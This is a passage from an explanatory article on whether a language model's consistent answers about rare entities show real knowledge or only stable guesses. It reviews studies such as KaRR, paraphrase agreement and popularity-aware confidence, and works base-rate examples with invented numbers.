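Much of the evidence shows that models often give unstable answers when they lack knowledge. In the test by Huang and colleagues, 84–95% of the instruction models' errors fell below the confidence threshold. Some of those answers may still have been stable, since a model will usually repeat an answer to which it assigns a probability of, say, 0.9.

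Changing the prompt also changes many wrong answers. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) varied the format of multiple-choice questions, for example by reordering the options. They counted a choice as stable if two randomly selected formats had at least an 80% chance of producing the same answer. Errors on TruthfulQA were mostly stable, while errors on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, were mostly unstable. One older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, changed its choice at least once on 23% of the TruthfulQA questions and 52% of the Med-HALT questions. Repeating a misconception learned from training text, as a model may do on TruthfulQA, is different from guessing about an entity that the text hardly mentions.

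Some models usually decline when they don't recognise a name. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, created 62,411 terms and names that didn't occur in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked six models whether each one existed, what it meant, and when or where it originated. Llama-3.1 8B answered 7.3% of the questions instead of declining, Qwen2.5-7B 9.1%, Mistral-7B 33.9% and Gemma 3 12B 73.3%.

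The form of the question mattered too. On average, the models treated an invented thing as real in 16.2% of cases when asked directly whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. The test left out names of people, so it doesn't show how often models guess a nationality from a surname. It also doesn't show whether the models would have given the same answers if the questions had been reworded.

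When models guess people's names, their wrong answers can vary in nationality. *NameBERT* (2026) examined 1,041 SimpleQA questions whose answers are people's names. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer about 60% of them. GPT-4o answered more often, and its wrong names suggested a mix of nationalities similar to that of the correct names. GPT-4o therefore didn't simply default to English names, but it may have used cues in the questions, such as choosing a Japanese name for a question about Japan.

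### Which questions and models favour stable guesses?

Stable guesses are most likely when the name hints at the answer. Saynova and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on invented entities and found 1,771 completions that were stable even though their tests detected no cue. Of these, 938 named the country or region of an invented capital, 790 gave a person's birthplace or citizenship, and only nine gave a field of work. They suspect that the form of a town's name suggests a country, just as a surname can suggest a nationality.

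A model can also guess consistently when a question has few plausible answers, as with religion in PopQA-TP. Questions with many possible answers and few hints, such as who directed an obscure film, should produce more scattered guesses.

Instruction training seems to matter more than model size. In one example from Ganesh and colleagues, reordering the options changed Llama-3 8B's answer to a medical question, while its instruction-trained version kept choosing the same unsuitable antibiotic. Huang and colleagues traced this kind of change through the training stages of a Llama-3.1 8B model. The base model made 63 confident errors. The number rose to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on preferences between answers, and 852 after training with automatically checked rewards.

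## Can consistency be used to tell whether a model knows a rare fact?

People often treat a consistent answer as a sign of knowledge. A model that knows where Josef Kittler received his doctorate should be able to name the university however the question is worded. If it answers Cambridge to one wording and Surrey to another, its correct answer seems to have depended on the phrasing. On this view, a model knows a fact only if it answers correctly under every clear, natural paraphrase.

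A model can pass a consistency test by guessing a person's nationality from their surname, without having stored anything about them. It can also fail the test despite having stored the fact, if it can't recall it under one of the wordings. Whether the test is wrong in these cases depends on what "knowing" means.

### Definitions of knowledge

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, took five definitions from philosophy and worked out what each would require of a language model.

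| Knowledge is ... | What a language model would need |
|---|---|
| A true belief that fits with one's other beliefs | Confidence in the fact and in everything that follows from it, and no belief that contradicts it |
| A justified true belief | Confidence in the fact, and reasoning or training text that supports it |
| A true belief reached through intellectual virtue | Confidence in the fact that comes only from aiming at the truth |
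| A belief that leads to correct predictions | Being probably right about the fact and about relevant things that follow from it |
| A basic state that can't be analysed further | The fact in some kind of internal "knowledge bank" |

The first definition supports the paraphrase test most directly. Two paraphrases express the same fact, so a model that is confident under one wording should be confident under the other. But the definition also requires the model's belief to be consistent with its other beliefs. Llama-3 8B correctly answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but it also answered that mammals don't lay eggs. It therefore doesn't know that platypuses are mammals under the first definition, though it does under the fourth, because its mistaken belief about mammals holds for nearly all of them.

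Many studies use a much weaker standard and count a fact as known after one correct completion. This counts lucky guesses as knowledge, which several of the definitions rule out, whether because a guess isn't a belief, isn't justified, or is correct only by accident.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. The virtue definition had the most support among philosophers (62%) and tied with the justification definition among computer scientists (57% each). Both definitions depend on how the model arrived at its answer, which can't be determined from consistency. Even then, some cases remain unclear. A Japanese surname is some evidence of Japanese citizenship, so a guess based on it is partly justified, but the evidence is about people with that surname in general. The useful standard for knowing a rare fact is therefore whether the model has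 stored that particular fact and can produce it.

### Why agreement means less for rare entities

Suppose a model answers consistently on 90% of the facts it knows and 20% of those it doesn't. Out of 1,000 facts about famous people, it knows 800. It will answer consistently on about 720 of these and about 40 of the other 200, so 95% of its consistent answers are about facts it knows. Out of 1,000 facts about obscure people, it knows 100. It will answer consistently on about 90 of these and about 180 of the other 900, so only 33% of its consistent answers are about facts it knows.

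| Share of facts the model knows | Consistent answers backed by knowledge | Inconsistent answers where it lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 67% |
| 60% | 87% | 84% |
| 10% | 33% | 99% |

Consistency separates known from unknown facts equally well in every row, since agreement multiplies the odds that the model knows the fact by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. That turns odds of 4 to 1 into 18 to 1, but odds of 1 to 9 into only 1 to 2. For agreement to imply knowledge 95% of the time in the last row, the model would have to give consistent answers on only about 0.5% of the facts it doesn't know.

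Consistency may also be a weaker signal for rare entities. If the model answers consistently about only 60% of the rare facts it knows, the 33% falls to 25%. If it instead gives default answers so often that it is consistent on 40% of the facts it doesn't know, the 33% falls to 20%.

Testing more wordings doesn't reveal guesses that stay the same in every wording. If the model makes such guesses for 5% of the facts it doesn't know, then at most 67% of its consistent answers about the obscure people can come from knowledge, however many wordings we try.

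### Comparing an answer with chance

One way to deal with stable guesses is to ask how likely the model would be to give the same answer without the relevant information. KaRR, a method that Dong, Xu and colleagues proposed in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* in 2023, does this with the probabilities that a model assigns to the correct answer. It combines many wordings and alternative names, and calculates two ratios:

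- the probability of the answer when the text names both the entity and the type of fact, divided by its probability when the text names only the entity;
- the same probability, divided by the answer's probability when the text names the type of fact but other entities.

The KaRR score is the square root of the product of the two ratios. The researchers counted a fact as known if the score was above 22, a threshold they chose to match human judgments of how much one model, GPT-2 XL, knew. The table applies the formula to invented probabilities.

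| Case | Entity and type of fact | Entity only | Type of fact only | KaRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer ("Canada") | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Guess from a surname ("Japan") | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 28 |
| Stored fact with a common answer | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 11 |
| Stored fact with a rare answer | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 224 |

KaRR correctly rejects the default answer, because the model would give it about almost anyone. But it accepts the guess from a surname, because naming the person makes "Japan" more likely. It is also stricter with common answers than with rare ones, so it could miss that the model has stored which famous university an obscure person attended.

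Dong and colleagues tested the first of these cases by replacing correct answers with common but wrong ones. KaRR counted 1.9% of these false facts as known, compared with 64% for a test that checked whether the answer was among the model's ten most likely completions. They didn't run a similar experiment for cues in names.

They also compared KaRR with human judgments of what GPT-2 XL knew about 410 facts, based on about ten prompts per fact. KaRR's rank correlation with the human scores was 0.43, compared with 0.22 for a strict test that required correct and consistent answers across paraphrases. KaRR identified 95% of the facts the model didn't reliably know, while the strict test identified 69%. However, a method that called every fact unknown would identify 100%, so the correlation is better evidence.

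KaRR is also limited in practice because it requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. It also requires the correct answer, so a researcher can use it to measure what a model knows, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't. Rare entities tend to have fewer alternative names, which leaves fewer variations to test.

### Agreement across rephrasings

A user who doesn't know the correct answer can still count how often the model gives the same answer. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) had Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models rephrase each multiple-choice science question ten times and answer each version. They took the most common option as the final answer and its share of the ten answers as the confidence score.

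Researchers often use AUROC to measure how well such a score separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Rephrasing had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.95, depending on the model, the questions and the style of rephrasing.

The method lowered Mistral's accuracy on the harder science questions from 74% to between 53% and 62%, possibly because some rephrasings destroyed the meaning of the question. A user could avoid much of this loss by keeping the answer to the original question and using the rephrasings only to judge how reliable it is.

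The paper also proposes a reason why agreement reflects confidence. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, A and B, and its internal score for A is higher by *g*. Its probability for A is then 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)). Each rephrasing shifts the score difference a little. If the shifts follow the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, the share of rephrasings for which the model chooses A equals this probability. Measured shifts often came close to this distribution.

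If this is right, agreement estimates the probability the model assigns to its answer. That is useful when a company doesn't reveal the probabilities, but it doesn't show whether the model's confidence came from a stored fact or from a cue such as a surname, since either can produce a high probability.

Plain agreement across wordings can also be a poor estimate of the chance that an answer is right. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested models on 7,731 facts, with five wordings each and a fixed list of possible answers. They compared three confidence scores: the model's probability for its answer under one wording, the share of wordings that produced the answer, and the answer's average probability across wordings, counting zero wherever the model chose a different answer. The table shows the average squared error of each score. Lower is better,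 and a constant score of 50% would get 0.25.

| Model | One wording | Plain agreement | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.241 | 0.273 | 0.130 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.155 | 0.153 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.130 | 0.110 | 0.076 |

With five wordings, plain agreement can't fall below 20%, since every answer agrees with itself. OPT-125M was right only 16% of the time, so even the lowest possible agreement score was higher than its average accuracy. Better models would have the same problem with very rare entities.

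The advantage of averaging may be partly due to the study's design. When wordings produced different answers, Kissling and colleagues evaluated the answer with the lowest probability. These answers are probably wrong more often, so a score that assigns them low confidence will look accurate. Their dataset avoids relying on rare Wikidata entries, so the results don't show how well averaging works for obscure entities.

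### Agreement across contexts

Researchers can test consistency by putting an irrelevant sentence before a question instead of rewording it. For example, in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) preceded "What EP did Rosalía release in 2019?" with a sentence saying that artists may release an EP in any year of their career. They collected 30 answers to each original question and 30 to versions with added sentences, then measured how much the distribution of answers changed. A smaller change meant a higher consistency score.

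They tested 16 models on six benchmarks. The table compares their method with three others on SimpleQA and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. Average precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, averaged over stricter and more lenient thresholds.

| Method | SimpleQA, AUROC | SimpleQA, average precision | CommonsenseQA, AUROC | CommonsenseQA, average precision |
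|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.490 | 0.151 | 0.542 | 0.746 |
| Agreement across paraphrases | 0.773 | 0.349 | 0.634 | 0.764 |
| Agreement across repeated answers | 0.792 | 0.368 | 0.643 | 0.756 |
| Consistency across contexts | 0.823 | 0.389 | 0.722 | 0.805 |

Consistency across contexts separated right from wrong answers better on SimpleQA than on CommonsenseQA, but its average precision for finding right answers was less than half as high on SimpleQA. This is the base-rate problem. The models got few SimpleQA questions right (roughly 15%, judging by the precision of the stated confidence, which was no better than chance), so even a good signal accepted many wrong answers. Consistency was much more reliable for finding wrong answers, with an average precision of 0.944. A high AUROC therefore doesn't mean that a user can trust the answers a method accepts.

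Agreement across paraphrases predicted correctness slightly less well than repeating the same question did on all six benchmarks. Wu and colleagues suggest that the language model writing the paraphrases sometimes changed their meaning. That explanation would fit the PopQA-TP regression, in which consistency across hand-written paraphrases slightly improved predictions even when the regression already included repeated answers.

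The new method compares two distributions, so a model that guesses at random in the same way with and without the added sentence could look fairly consistent. The method also can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives in every context. The paper calls questions with such answers "biased", but it identifies them only by checking the model's answers against the correct ones.

Detecting errors that a model repeats every time seems to require evidence other than agreement between its answers. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise errors from a model's internal activity. On these repeated errors, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.75–0.86 when trained and tested on the same dataset. Adding a second model's internal activity as it read the same answer raised the AUROC to 0.81–0.93. A second model can help when it knows something the first doesn't, which is less likely for a fact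 that few models have learned.

### Do different tests agree on what a model doesn't know?

Methods that measure the same underlying knowledge should mostly agree. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on academic subjects and one on everyday situations. The methods used the probability of the answer, the model's stated confidence, a classifier trained on the model's internal activity, an added "none of the above" option, a request for the model to check its answer, and a question about whether it needed more information. None of the six measured agreement across paraphrases.

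Each method sorted questions by whether the model knew the answer. For Mistral 7B, the "none of the above" method and the stated-confidence method sorted 54% of the academic questions the same way, but only 7% of the everyday ones.

The 7% agreement looks worse than chance mostly because the methods accepted very different numbers of questions. If one method accepts 95% of questions and another accepts 5%, they can't agree on more than 10%. Some thresholds were extreme, such as 0.98, which rejected nearly every question, or 0.01, which accepted nearly every question. The low figure shows that the methods can't be used interchangeably, but not that their underlying scores rank questions in opposite orders.

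When Zhao and colleagues added a simple example question to Mistral's prompt, the method based on probabilities gave nearly the same results as before about which answers Mistral knew. But on questions the method classified as known both times, Mistral chose the same answer only 68% of the time.

### Taking popularity into account

The same signal is weaker evidence of a correct answer when the entity is rare, so it makes sense to include popularity when estimating whether the model is right. A model's own confidence doesn't adjust enough for popularity. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*, found that Qwen2-7B gave its answers an average probability of 78% on questions about who performed a song and 75% on questions about where a basketball player was born. It answered 26% of the song questions and 10% of the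 player questions correctly.

They tested Qwen2-7B, Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 on these questions and on questions about film directors. They measured popularity in three ways: the number of Wikipedia language editions covering the entity in the question, the same number for the model's answer, and the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both. A small neural network combined these measures with the model's confidence to predict whether each answer was right.

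Adding all three raised the share of correct predictions from 78.4% to 83.7%, an average gain of 5.24 percentage points. The table shows averages over the three models and lists the datasets by how popular the entities in their questions are, from most to least.

| Dataset | Agreement across repeated answers | Confidence only | Confidence and popularity | Gain from popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
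| Films | 84.3% | 86.3% | 94.1% | 7.7 points |
| Songs | 82.6% | 79.1% | 84.1% | 5.0 points |
| Basketball players | 61.2% | 69.9% | 72.9% | 3.0 points |

The gain was smallest for the most obscure entities, where users need it most, but the datasets also ask for different types of fact. On the basketball questions, always predicting "wrong" would be right 87% of the time for Llama-3 and 90% for Qwen2, far above the reported scores. The scores for these two models apparently come from equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so they aren't directly comparable between datasets. If the answers were balanced this way, agreement was barely better than a coin flip on basketball players, at 54% and 52%.

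Most of the improvement also came from counting the Wikipedia articles that mention both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. Adding this count raised the average by 4.5 points, while adding only the popularity of the entity in the question raised it by 0.7. If a film and a director appear together in many articles, the director probably did make the film, so counting those articles partly checks the answer against Wikipedia. This requires outside data and will work less well for facts that Wikipedia rarely mentions.

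Ni and colleagues also asked the models to rate how familiar they were with the entities and the connection between them. These ratings require no outside data, but using them raised the average only to 80.3%.

### What a user can infer

If a model gives the same answer about a rare entity under several wordings, that answer is more likely to be right than one that varies, but it is often still too unreliable to depend on. Agreement means little when the answer is easy to guess, such as a country or a religion, and more when it is an unusual name or an exact date. A user can also borrow KaRR's idea of a comparison and ask the same question about other obscure people, including some with similar names. If the model gives the same answer for all of them, it is probably guessing.

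The model matters too, because a large model may know a lot about an entity that few people look up. In the tests of storage and recall, Gemini-3-Pro could recall about 60% of the facts from the least viewed Wikipedia pages without thinking. At the rates in the invented example, 87% of its consistent answers about such facts would come from knowing the fact, compared with 33% for a model that knows 10% of these facts.

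Disagreement across paraphrases is stronger evidence when the entity is rare. In the example where the model knows 10% of the facts, it lacks the fact in 99% of the cases where its answers vary, and in 95% even if its knowledge of rare facts is brittle. But a strong model may have stored the fact and failed to recall it, so it can be worth letting the model think before it answers, or looking the fact up. Picking the most common answer is riskier, since it may only be the model's most frequent guess.

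One correct answer doesn't show that the model knew the fact. In the earlier example of equally robust rare facts, about a third of the correct answers were lucky guesses. Asking the question again in different words exposes most of these, provided that the guesses vary with the wording.
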